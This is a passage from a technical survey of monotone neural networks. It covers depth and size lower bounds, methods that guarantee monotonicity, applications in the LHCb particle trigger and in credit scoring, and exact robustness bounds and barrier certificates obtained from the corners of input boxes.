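Input-convex ReLU networks can compute the maximum of n numbers, but Bakaev and colleagues proved that they need exactly n − 1 hidden layers. To build such a network, let R₁ = 0 and, for k from 2 to n,

R_k = ReLU(R_(k−1) + x_(k−1) − x_k).

By induction, x_k + R_k is the maximum of the first k numbers, so the network outputs x_n + R_n. All the negative weights are on inputs.

To prove that fewer layers aren't enough, Bakaev and colleagues again represent each function by the solid whose corners are its gradients. For the maximum of n numbers, this solid is a simplex with n corners (a triangle for n = 3). If a simplex is a sum of solids, each of them must be a single point or a shifted or rescaled copy of that simplex, so adding functions can't produce a simplex with more corners than the solids being added. A ReLU layer can add only one corner, and a linear function starts with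 one, so n corners require at least n − 1 layers.

An unconstrained network can compute the maximum by comparing numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For 1,000 numbers, this takes 10 hidden layers, compared with 999 for an input-convex network. The pairwise method requires subtracting one hidden value from another, which an input-convex network cannot do. But each of the 999 layers needs only one ReLU, so the input-convex network is very deep but not large.

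Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that two hidden layers are always enough for a free ReLU network. This makes the contrast in depth as large as possible, but using so few layers can take many neurons. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) constructs a network that computes the maximum of N numbers with 2^O(N log N) neurons in its second layer.

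For every k, Bakaev and colleagues found a function of three inputs that a free network with two hidden layers and O(k²) neurons can compute, but no input-convex network with k hidden layers can. The solid associated with this function has a large connected patch of triangles on its surface. Each layer of an input-convex network can account for only one corner of the solid, and removing these corners must break up the whole patch. The number of corners required grows with the square root of the patch's area.

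ReLU networks with non-negative weights can also need many layers. Starting from m₀ = 0, let m_k = ReLU(x_k + m_(k−1)), a running total that resets to zero whenever it would go negative. A network with non-negative weights needs n hidden layers to compute m_n, while one with unrestricted weights needs only two.

These depth results apply to exact computation with ReLUs. According to Bakaev and colleagues, work by Valerdi implies that input-convex networks need only about log n layers to compute the maximum of n inputs if each unit takes the larger of two values instead of applying a ReLU.

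### Average error and realistic sizes

The size bounds for threshold networks apply when the error must be small at every input, while training usually aims for a small average error. Mikulincer and Reichman left open whether non-negative networks also need to be much larger when only the average squared error must be small. The answer depends on which inputs one averages over.

For some distributions, the gap is still exponential. This follows from Cavalar and colleagues' proof, whose first step also applies to circuits that make mistakes. On their mix of graphs, no monotone circuit of less than exponential size is right much more than half the time. Comparing the output of a non-negative threshold network of less than exponential size with any cut-off gives a small monotone circuit, so the network exceeds the cut-off on graphs without a perfect matching at least about as often as on graphs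 with one. Its mean squared error is therefore at least 1/4 − o(1), essentially no better than always answering 1/2. A free network of polynomial size makes no errors.

Other functions are also hard on average. *Hardness of clique approximation for monotone circuits* (2025) notes that Alon and Boppana's clique bound already held for a particular kind of random input. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) proves bounds for a family of functions, and these bounds hold even if the circuit is right only slightly more than half the time.

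All these distributions are specially chosen, and the gap for matching disappears under a more natural one. If each edge is present with probability 1/2, a large graph almost always has a perfect matching, so a network that always outputs 1 is almost always right. Whether some other monotone function gives an exponential gap on uniformly random inputs still seems to be open. Partial results exist for CNF formulas, which are ANDs of ORs. *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) describes a monotone function of n bits that a CNF formula of size O(n) can approximate, while one without negations needs size at least n².

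The bounds are also of little use for networks of ordinary size. If the hidden constant in 2^Ω(√n) were 1, the bound for matching with n = 100 would be only 1,024 gates, for a problem with 10,000 inputs. The benchmark datasets in the last section have between two and eight monotone inputs, and small monotone networks did well on them. A lender with such a problem has little reason to expect that a monotone network must be exponentially larger. The risk is greater when a function has many monotone inputs and its value depends on how they combine, as in matching.

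Very few negations are enough to avoid the exponential increase in size. Andrades cites a theorem by Fischer that any circuit with N inputs can be rebuilt with at most ⌈log₂(N + 1)⌉ NOT gates and only a polynomial increase in size. A NOT gate is a threshold neuron with one negative weight, so a threshold network on a million bits needs only 20 negative weights to come within a polynomial factor of the smallest network with unrestricted weights. But once a network has even a few negative weights, the weights' signs alone no longer guarantee that it is monotone.

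## Guaranteeing monotonicity without restricting the signs of weights

A network whose weights can have any sign can still be made monotone by constraining its derivative, a table of its values or its steepness. Alternatively, one can train it freely and check afterwards whether it is monotone.

### Monotone in some inputs only

Most applications need only partial monotonicity, which is monotonicity in a set S of inputs whose effect has a known direction. A function f is partially monotone in S if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x_i ≤ y_i for every input i in S and x and y agree on all the other inputs. The other inputs can change the size of a monotone input's effect but not its direction. For example, extra income might raise a credit score a lot for long loans and only slightly for short ones.

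A sign-constrained network can leave some inputs free of the monotonicity requirement if it receives each of those inputs together with its negative. Raising a free input then lowers its negative, so when two cases differ in a free input, neither is at least as large as the other in every coordinate, and monotonicity does not restrict how their outputs compare.

Testing each input separately around one data point can miss violations of monotonicity. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a ReLU network trained on COMPAS, a criminal records dataset, with a penalty for non-monotone behaviour. For one person in the data, the output rose with each of the four monotone inputs when the others stayed fixed, but lowering several of them together also raised the output. If the same inputs are lowered one at a time, at least one step must raise the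 output, but that step starts from a different point than the person tested. A complete check therefore has to cover the whole input space.

### Integrating a positive function

A function of one variable is increasing if its derivative is positive. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore use a network to represent the derivative and integrate it:

F(x, u) = β(u) + ∫₀ˣ f(t, u) dt

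Here x is the monotone input and u stands for the free inputs. The derivative of F with respect to x is f(x, u), which is always positive because the final activation of f is e^z for negative z and z + 1 otherwise. The weights of f can therefore have any sign, and the function β is also unrestricted.

This construction can approximate any function of x with a continuous, positive derivative, because an ordinary network can approximate the derivative.

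The drawback is that each prediction requires computing an integral. Wehenkel and Louppe estimate it from the values of f at a set of points, and they need more points when f changes quickly. The gradient used for training is also an integral, so they can sum it one point at a time, which keeps memory use from growing with the number of points.

The guarantee holds for the exact integral, but a poor numerical estimate can make F decrease even when f is never negative. Suppose f is 0.1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 1 and 0.1 at t = 2, and each integral is estimated as the width of the interval times the average of f at its two endpoints. The estimated increase in F is 5.05 from 0 to 1 but only 0.2 from 0 to 2, so the estimated F falls between 1 and 2.

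A more serious limit is that the formula handles only one monotone input. Adding a second integral for a second input works only if neither integrand depends on the other monotone input, so the sum can't represent interactions between the two, such as x₁x₂. If the first integrand did depend on x₂, F could fall as x₂ rose.

Wehenkel and Louppe wanted to model probability distributions, and for this they needed monotonicity in only one input at a time. Their method transforms each variable with an increasing function that depends on the variables before it, and such a function always has an inverse. The method did better than earlier monotone transformations on four of six datasets.

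### Ordering the values in a table

A lattice is a table of values at the corners of a grid, with interpolation in between. With two inputs between 0 and 1 and one value θ per corner, a common form is

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁x₂θ₁₁.

The function's slope in x₁ is (1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁), a weighted average of the increases along the square's two edges in the x₁ direction. The function is therefore monotone in x₁ exactly when θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁. If the function need not be monotone in x₂, training imposes no inequality in that direction.

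Gupta and colleagues introduced monotone tables of this kind in 2016, and You and colleagues built deep lattice networks from them in 2017. Tan reports that companies have used them in ranking systems.

The table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With only two grid values per input, the 13 inputs of COMPAS need 8,192 corner values, and the 28 inputs of the loan dataset need 268 million. Deep lattice networks avoid this by combining many small lattices, but they still need many parameters. The one Liu and colleagues used for comparison on COMPAS had 31,403 parameters.

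### Limiting the slope and adding it back

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in every input is between −λ and λ, for some chosen λ. They then add a linear term for the monotone inputs:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the inputs in S)

The guarantee takes two lines. For any input i in S,

∂f/∂x_i = ∂g/∂x_i + λ
≥ −λ + λ = 0.

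Free inputs are simply left out of the sum.

The same bound limits the network's sensitivity. The slope of f is between 0 and 2λ in each monotone input and between −λ and λ in each free one. Suppose a classifier accepts inputs whose score f is above a cut-off. If a score is m away from the cut-off, changing the decision requires changes to the inputs whose sizes add up to at least m/(2λ).

This is the clearest case of a single design that provides both monotonicity and robustness to small changes, but the two properties come from different parts of the design. Without the linear term, the network would be just as robust but not necessarily monotone. A network with non-negative weights is monotone, but its slope has no fixed limit.

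Among monotone functions, the construction excludes only the steep ones. If f has slopes within the ranges above, subtracting the linear term leaves a function g with slopes between −λ and λ. A larger λ allows steeper functions but weakens the robustness guarantee in proportion.

To keep g within its limit, one can cap the size of every weight in the first layer and the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit in later layers. The slope of g in any one input then cannot exceed the product of the caps, provided the activations don't increase it.

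Because the limit applies to each input separately, f can be flat in two monotone inputs at once. Where it is, g has slope −λ in both, so the Euclidean length of g's gradient is at least √2 λ. Limiting that length to λ instead would prevent f from being flat in both inputs at once.

Flat regions are also hard for ReLU networks to represent. To make f flat, g has to fall at the maximum rate, and a ReLU network with capped weights often can't do this because units that are off contribute no slope. Nolte and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of units, for example turning (3, 1) into (1, 3). Sorting reorders values without shrinking any slope. Anil, Lucas and Grosse had proved that GroupSort networks with the caps above can approximate every function that meets the slope limit. Nolte and colleagues also used another way of scaling the weights,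 for which they had no such proof.

### Choosing which particle collisions to keep

Nolte and colleagues designed the method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. LHCb can store only about 10 gigabytes of the roughly 4 terabytes of data its detector produces each second, so software called a trigger decides in real time which collisions to keep. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the part of the trigger that looks for particles containing a beauty quark. These particles typically travel about a centimetre before decaying.

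One of its networks examines pairs of particle tracks and has nine inputs. It is monotone in four of them, which measure momentum across the beam and how far the tracks miss the collision point. A larger value of any of these makes a beauty decay more likely. If every input shifts by up to ε, the score can change by at most (4 × 2 + 5)λε = 13λε. The physicists chose λ so that errors within the detector's resolution could not change the score much.

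Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider wanted monotonicity because the most interesting particles might be ones that no simulation includes. An ordinary network had learned to reject tracks that started very far from the collision, since many such tracks in the training data were errors. On simulated decays of a type absent from training, Delaney and colleagues found that the monotone network kept more of the particles that had flown furthest than an unconstrained network of the same size, and did about as well on the rest. In an earlier, simplified test, Nolte and colleagues found that the monotone network lost a few percent of the signal overall. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the new trigger outperforms the decision trees it replaced.

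The guarantee covers only the network's inputs, and a particle's lifetime is not one of them, though several inputs are closely related to it. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, found that the trigger kept fewer of the longest-lived particles. LHCb now records about five visible collisions at once, and tracks from different collisions can look like one long-lived particle, so the networks had learned to penalise long lifetimes through their unconstrained inputs. For lifetimes above 4 picoseconds, the share of particles that the two-track network kept fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond. Adding a training penalty reduced the drop to about 1.1 points.

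Another LHCb system gives some evidence about the effect of the slope limit alone. Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, compared slope-limited networks for recognising muons and electrons with otherwise identical networks that had practically no limit. Under normal simulated conditions they performed identically. When the physicists moved two muon stations 20 mm in opposite directions, the limited network found 83% of muons, compared with 75% for the unlimited one. When they made electron signals 30% wider, the figures were 81% and 76%. These gains are modest, and the distortions were larger than the physicists expect in practice. The physicists also did not choose the distortions to fool the network, as an attacker would.

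### Training freely and checking afterwards

Liu and colleagues place no restriction on the weights. They train a ReLU network with a penalty for negative slopes in the monotone inputs, measured at 1,024 random points per training step. They then search for the lowest slope anywhere in a box of allowed inputs. If that slope is negative, they increase the penalty and train again.

The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable z that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The earlier example, ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 1) with x between −1 and 2, has slope z₁ − 0.5z₂. The slope would be −0.5 if z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, but that is impossible because x would have to be both at most 0 and at least 1. The lowest slope the solver can find is 0, so the function is monotone.

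Exact solutions become impractical with around 1,000 such variables. Solvers can stop early and return a lower bound on the slope, which certifies the network as monotone if it is not negative. But a loose bound can be negative even when the network is monotone. If z₁ and z₂ can be fractions, the standard constraints allow x = 0, z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0.5 in the example, so the bound is −0.25.

Liu and colleagues split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and require every block to be monotone. This is stricter than necessary, since two decreasing blocks in a row would also give an increasing function. With one-layer blocks, checking monotonicity would reduce to checking the signs of the weights.

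*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, also 2020) instead repairs the predictions of a network that isn't monotone. Given an input x, the method returns the network's highest output among all inputs that are no larger than x in S and equal to it elsewhere. Raising x in S only adds inputs to this set, so the result can't fall. If a network predicts values of 10, 14, 12 and 16 for houses with 2, 3, 4 and 5 rooms, the repaired values are 10, 14, 14 and 16.

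The repair never increases the worst-case error when the true function h is monotone. Suppose the network is within ε of h everywhere. The repaired value at x is the network's highest output over inputs at or below x. If that output occurs at x′, it is at most h(x′) + ε, which is at most h(x) + ε. It is also at least the network's output at x, which is at least h(x) − ε.

In the experiments, ordinary networks were often far from monotone. On the car fuel dataset, up to half of the data points had a counterexample, another input that proved a violation of monotonicity. The repair barely changed the mean squared error there, which went from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on the inputs chosen. On the heart disease dataset, accuracy stayed at 85%.

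This makes prediction slower because a solver has to find the highest output for every new input, which added a few seconds for small networks and more for larger ones. Finding the worst violation anywhere in the input space took 48 minutes for a single monotone input, since the solver had to search over both members of the pair. Sivaraman and colleagues also add counterexamples to the training data, which makes the network more accurate but doesn't guarantee monotonicity without the repair.

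### The difficulty of checking

Checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. Wurm showed in September 2026 that this is the same worst-case complexity as verifying the network's robustness, and the same solvers can handle both problems. Earlier work had established the complexity of checking monotonicity, but Wurm's proof is more direct.

Any logical formula can be turned into a ReLU network g that outputs 0 everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. If some assignment does, g reaches 1 at the corresponding input. For t between 0 and 1, the function max(0, g(z) − t) falls as t rises from 0 wherever g(z) is positive, and stays at 0 wherever g(z) is 0. It is therefore monotone (non-decreasing) in t exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast test for monotonicity would also be a fast test for satisfiability, which probably doesn't exist.

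For sigmoid networks, the problem is ∀ℝ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomial equations and inequalities is true for all real numbers. That task is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP, and probably harder. Wurm argues that this is why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or can fail to reach an answer.

### How the methods compare

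| Method | Guarantee | Functions it can approximate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Monotone in one input, if the integral is accurate | All smooth increasing functions of that input | Many network evaluations per prediction |
| Lattice | Monotone in any chosen inputs | All monotone functions, with a fine enough grid | Table size exponential in the number of inputs |
| Slope limit plus linear term | Monotone in any chosen inputs, with bounded sensitivity | Monotone functions with slopes within the limit | Less robustness for steeper functions |
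| Checking after training | Monotone within the box checked | Limited by the block-by-block check in deep networks | Repeated training and a possibly exponential search |
| Repairing predictions | Monotone in any chosen inputs | All monotone functions | A solver run for every prediction |

The next table gives accuracy on three datasets and error on two, as in the earlier comparison of sign-constrained networks. The last two rows show sign-constrained methods for reference. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, from 2026, combines positive weights with learned increasing curves. The table omits the integration method because every dataset has at least two monotone inputs.

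| Method | COMPAS | Loan defaults | Heart disease | Blog error | Car error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone boosted trees | 68.5% | 63.7% | – | 0.176 | – |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | 0.158 | – |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | – | – | 86% | – | 8.81 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 0.160 | 7.58 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 |
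| *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* | 69.6% | 65.5% | 90% | 0.154 | 6.7 |

The newer methods are slightly ahead, but researchers often copied the older figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences mean little. The 2026 car result also has a reported uncertainty of 4.2, which is larger than its lead over most of the others. Nolte and colleagues needed only 37 parameters on COMPAS, compared with 23,112 for Liu and colleagues. This suggests that the dataset is too simple to show which method can represent more complicated functions.

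Results for plain non-negative networks vary between papers. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found that these networks did poorly on most of its six datasets.

Tan objects to measuring how much monotonicity reduces performance by comparing constrained models with unconstrained ones, because lenders can already get guaranteed monotonicity from boosted trees. On this view, the fair comparison is among monotone models, as in the table, where most of the networks beat the trees. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found that constraining boosted trees to be monotone slightly reduced their ability to rank borrowers by risk and had a larger effect on the accuracy of their predicted probabilities.

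Few benchmarks test functions that are monotone in every input. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* includes one that uses random polynomials with positive coefficients. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.10 for a recent lattice method, 0.05 for the paper's own network and 0.02 for Igel's smooth min-max network. The same kind of network without the monotonicity constraint overfitted badly and had an error of about 16,000.

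## Exact bounds from the corners of an input box

Monotonicity makes it easy to find a network's lowest and highest outputs over a box of inputs. Let the box have lower corner l and upper corner u, so that it contains every x with l ≤ x ≤ u. If f is monotone, then every such x satisfies

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

Both corners belong to the box, so f(l) is the lowest output and f(u) the highest, and no tighter bounds exist. If the network has several monotone outputs, the same two evaluations give the exact range of each.

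This argument uses only monotonicity, so it applies to min-max networks, lattices and every other monotone design. If f is monotone in only some inputs, one can find its maximum by setting those inputs to their highest values and searching over the rest.

For an ordinary network, the highest output may be at any corner or inside the box. An image with 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a box around it has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* that checking robustness is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks. Most practical methods therefore compute bounds that are valid but not exact.

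### Interval bound propagation

The simplest such method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which two research groups introduced in 2018. It passes an interval for each number through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose the numbers entering a layer have intervals with centres c and radii r. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) gives formulas for the intervals after multiplying by the weight matrix W and adding the bias b. Their centres are Wc + b and their radii are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the activation to both ends of each interval. The whole process takes about as much computation as four network evaluations, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

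The resulting interval always contains the true range, but it can be much too wide because IBP treats the numbers entering a layer as if they varied independently, although they all depend on the same inputs.

Non-negative weights remove this problem. Since |W| = W, the new intervals run from W(c − r) + b to W(c + r) + b. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) shows that each lower bound then depends only on earlier lower bounds, and each upper bound only on earlier upper bounds. The IBP bounds are therefore the network's outputs at l and u, so they are exact.

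The earlier two-layer network, with hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₁), shows the difference. If each input is within 0.5 of 1, the box runs from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5) and each hidden unit ranges from 1.5 to 4.5.

| Output weights | True range | Outputs at l and u | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 1] | 4.5 to 13.5 | 4.5 and 13.5 | 4.5 to 13.5 |
| [2, −1] | 0.5 to 5.5 | 1.5 and 4.5 | −1.5 to 7.5 |

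With the weight of −1, the output is 4x₂ − x₁ throughout the box. It is lowest at (1.5, 0.5) and highest at (0.5, 1.5), so the outputs at l and u are not valid bounds. IBP gets its lower bound of −1.5 by combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. No input produces both, because the lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.5 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 1.5.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives a formula for the excess width in networks without activations. With two layers and an input radius r, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. The IBP radius is larger when paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs, because IBP adds the absolute values of their weights instead of letting them cancel. The formula applies to the example because both hidden units stay active throughout the box. The true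 radius is (|2 − 3| + 4) × 0.5 = 2.5, and the IBP radius is (2 + 3 + 4) × 0.5 = 4.5.

Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary for IBP to be exact. Mao and colleagues proved that IBP is exact on every box for a two-layer linear network if and only if all paths between the same input and output have the same sign. The same condition is sufficient for ReLU networks, because a single corner of the box then moves every path in the direction that raises the output. The condition is still very restrictive, since in a two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, a designer can choose only 19 of the 100 input-output signs freely.

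A monotone network that breaks this condition has exact corner bounds but may have loose IBP bounds. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 1) is monotone and ranges from 0 to 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. Evaluating f at the two endpoints gives exactly this range, whereas IBP gives −0.5 to 2.

In networks without the sign constraint, the IBP range can be much wider than the true range. Mao and colleagues define "tightness" as the true width divided by the IBP width, and show that in randomly initialised linear networks it falls polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth. For the earlier network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and random signs, the IBP range would typically be about 100 times as wide as the true range, because IBP ignores the cancellation between paths.

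Mao and colleagues found that training a network to have small IBP bounds makes those bounds almost exact, but this training also lowers accuracy. Training methods that don't use IBP barely improved tightness and gave more accurate but less robust networks. A non-negative network has exact bounds without any special training, but it can represent fewer functions.

### The largest safe radius

Suppose a classifier accepts an input when a monotone score f is at least t, and an attacker can change every input by up to r. The lowest score the attacker can reach is

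f(x₁ − r, …, x_d − r),

which never rises as r grows. The decision is therefore safe up to some radius and unsafe beyond it, and one can find that radius by bisection. Start with a safe radius and an unsafe one, test the midpoint, and keep the half of the interval where the answer changes. Each test takes one network evaluation, so 20 evaluations narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. For a rejected input, one raises the inputs instead of lowering them.

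In the example with output weights [2, 1], the score at (1, 1) is 9. With t = 6 and starting radii of 0 and 1, the tests go as follows.

| Radius tested | Lowest score | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | No |
| 0.25 | 6.75 | Yes |
| 0.375 | 5.625 | No |
| 0.3125 | 6.1875 | Yes |

The radius is between 0.3125 and 0.375, and further tests narrow this range toward the exact value, 1/3. At any radius above 1/3, the lower corner is a successful attack.

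According to Zhang and colleagues, most leading verification methods also use bisection, but with an approximate test at each step. Such a test can fail to prove that a safe radius is safe, so the radius it finds may be too small. For example, with output weights [2, −1], the score at (1, 1) is 3. If t = 1, the true safe radius is 0.4, but IBP proves safety only up to 0.22. Checking only the lower corner would give a radius of 0.67, which is wrong because this network isn't monotone.

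### Wide ranges and several classes

An exact range can still be too wide to be useful, because raising every input of a non-negative network at once makes all the contributions add up. Suppose a score has a slope of 0.01 in each of 784 pixels, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction. The exact range is then 784 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.57 wide, although no single pixel can change the score by more than 0.001. If the score starts 0.5 above the cut-off, the corner where every pixel is 0.1 lower puts it below the cut-off, so the model itself is vulnerable and better bounds wouldn't help.

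In classifiers with one score per class, the predicted class depends on the differences between scores, and the difference between two monotone functions need not be monotone. For example, if A = x + 1 and B = x, with x between 0 and 3, then A ranges exactly from 1 to 4 and B from 0 to 3. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which class wins, even though A is always ahead by 1. Mao and colleagues therefore state their condition for exact certification in terms of score differences. In their small worked example, the losing class always trailed the winner by at least 0.3, but the IBP bounds allowed it a lead of 0.6.

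One way to bound the difference between two scores is to track how each depends on the inputs. For sigmoid networks, verification software often replaces each activation with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below. Zhang and colleagues found that lines closer to the curve overall don't always give better bounds. In one example, such lines bounded the difference between two scores from −0.079 to 6.073, which leaves open which class scores higher. Tangents at the two ends of each neuron's interval gave 0.177 to 5.817, which proves that the first class always scores higher.

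They also proved that, if all the weights are non-negative, keeping each neuron's interval as narrow as possible gives the tightest approximation of the whole network. In the cases their proofs cover, their method increased the certified radius by up to 251%. For a single monotone score, though, the two corners give the exact bounds without approximation.

### Networks that never underestimate

The corner argument can also provide a guarantee over a whole domain. Engineers sometimes replace a slow simulation with a fast network, whose errors may be much more dangerous in one direction than the other. If the network underestimates a car's braking distance, for instance, the car may crash. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) train a network g that provably never underestimates a monotone function f.

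They cover the domain with boxes. For each box, with corners l and u, they require the network's value at the lower corner to be at least the true value at the upper corner, so g(l) ≥ f(u). If g is monotone too, every x in the box satisfies

g(x) ≥ g(l) ≥ f(u) ≥ f(x).

A finite number of comparisons therefore proves that g is at least f everywhere. The drawback is that g must exceed f at each box's lower corner by at least as much as f rises across the box. For example, if f(x) = x and the boxes have width 0.1, g must exceed f by at least 0.1 at every lower corner.

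Smaller boxes reduce this error, but on a regular grid the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues start with one box, halve it along every input dimension, and keep splitting each resulting box until f rises by less than a chosen amount across it or the box is small enough. This concentrates the boxes where f changes quickly, but in the worst case their number still grows exponentially.

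When f is available only as a list of data points, the smallest known value of f among the data points at or above u can replace f(u). Since f is monotone, that value can't be lower than f(u).

The network has non-negative weights and tanh activations, and training penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If training still leaves some of the inequalities unsatisfied, Gauffriau and colleagues enlarge the network and retrain. Adding the largest shortfall to the output bias would be a simpler fix and would keep the network monotone.

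They tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. The aircraft takes a certain action only when the simulated quantity passes a safety test, so an overestimate makes it act less often but never unsafely. They trained on 150,000 grid points and compared the following networks.

| Network | Typical error (RMSE) | Test points not underestimated | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
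| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone, with grid boxes | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The network with the proof was only slightly less accurate than the one with an added margin of 300, but both safe networks had errors about 90 times as large as the ordinary network's. Gauffriau and colleagues considered this acceptable for the application. The network stores 17,088 numbers, about a tenth as many as the dataset, so it can run on board where the full table could not. With boxes adapted to the data, the error rose to 445.7.

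### Systems that change over time

A dynamical system is a rule for how a state changes over time. In discrete time, the rule is x_(t+1) = f(x_t, w_t), where x_t is the state and w_t is an outside input, such as a disturbance or a control action. The system is monotone if x ≤ y and w ≤ v imply f(x, w) ≤ f(y, v). One example is a simple motorway model in which the state lists the density of cars on each segment, and a higher density on one segment now never leads to a lower density on any segment later.

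For a monotone system, two simulations bound all the others. One starts from the lowest initial state with the lowest disturbances, and the other from the highest initial state with the highest disturbances. In their paper on *TIRA*, a software toolbox for calculating which states a system can reach, Meyer, Devonport and Arcak (2019) show that these two simulations give the smallest box containing all the reachable states. For systems that aren't monotone, they use mixed-monotone bounds, which are generally looser.

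A simulation covers only a finite time. To prove that a system never becomes unsafe, researchers use a barrier certificate, a function B with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η that satisfies these conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ γ at every initial state.
2. B(x) ≥ η at every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ δ, then B(f(x, w)) ≤ δ for every disturbance w.

The system starts with B at most δ, and the third condition keeps B from rising above δ. B is greater than δ in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one.

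These conditions involve infinitely many states. If both B and the system are monotone, one can divide the state space into boxes and check only their corners. Let each box have corners l and u, and let w̄ be the highest disturbance. The checks are:

1. B(u) ≤ γ for every box in a set that covers the initial states.
2. B(l) ≥ η for every box in a set that covers the unsafe states.
3. For every box, if B(l) ≤ δ, then B(f(u, w̄)) ≤ δ.

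To see why the third check is enough, suppose x lies in a box and B(x) ≤ δ. Then B(l) ≤ B(x) ≤ δ, so the check gives B(f(u, w̄)) ≤ δ. Since f(x, w) ≤ f(u, w̄), B(f(x, w)) ≤ δ as well. Each check needs at most one simulated step and doesn't require knowing the simulator's equations.

In November 2026, Alavi and colleagues proved that if the unsafe set is upper closed, meaning that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, then a monotone certificate exists whenever any certificate does. Traffic jams and overdoses are examples of such unsafe sets. Suppose the system is safe, and let R contain every state at or below some reachable state. Define B to be γ on R and η + 1 elsewhere.

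- B is monotone, because every state below a member of R is also in R.
- No unsafe state is in R. Otherwise, some reachable state above it would also be unsafe.
- The system can't leave R. If x is below a reachable state y, then f(x, w) is below f(y, w), which is also reachable.

B is therefore a monotone certificate. The theorem guarantees that one exists, but not that training will find it or that a given set of boxes is fine enough to verify it.

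### Learning certificates with Max-Monotone Networks

Alavi and colleagues represent B with the Max-Monotone Networks described earlier. In most of their experiments, the networks had three branches, each with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and one branch received only the largest coordinate of the state. The training loss measures how badly the corner checks fail. If the loss reaches exactly zero, B is a valid certificate. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks or splits the boxes and trains again.

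| System | State variables | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Protein production | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Oscillators on a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Two earlier methods failed on all four systems. One searches for counterexamples and found no certificate within 12 hours. The other samples the state space densely and ran out of memory, since its sample count grows at least as fast as 2^n for n state variables. Neither method uses monotonicity, so the comparison is mostly evidence that assuming monotonicity helps.

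Alavi and colleagues also tried a non-negative network and one of Sill's min-max networks on the traffic and population examples, with about the same number of parameters. Neither produced a certificate within 12 hours. This is better evidence for the new architecture, although the largest-coordinate branch is as well suited to these two examples as to the oscillator network.

The number of simulator queries provably grows at most linearly with the input dimension n if the number of boxes doesn't grow with n. This is a strong condition, since just halving the range of every coordinate produces 2^n boxes.

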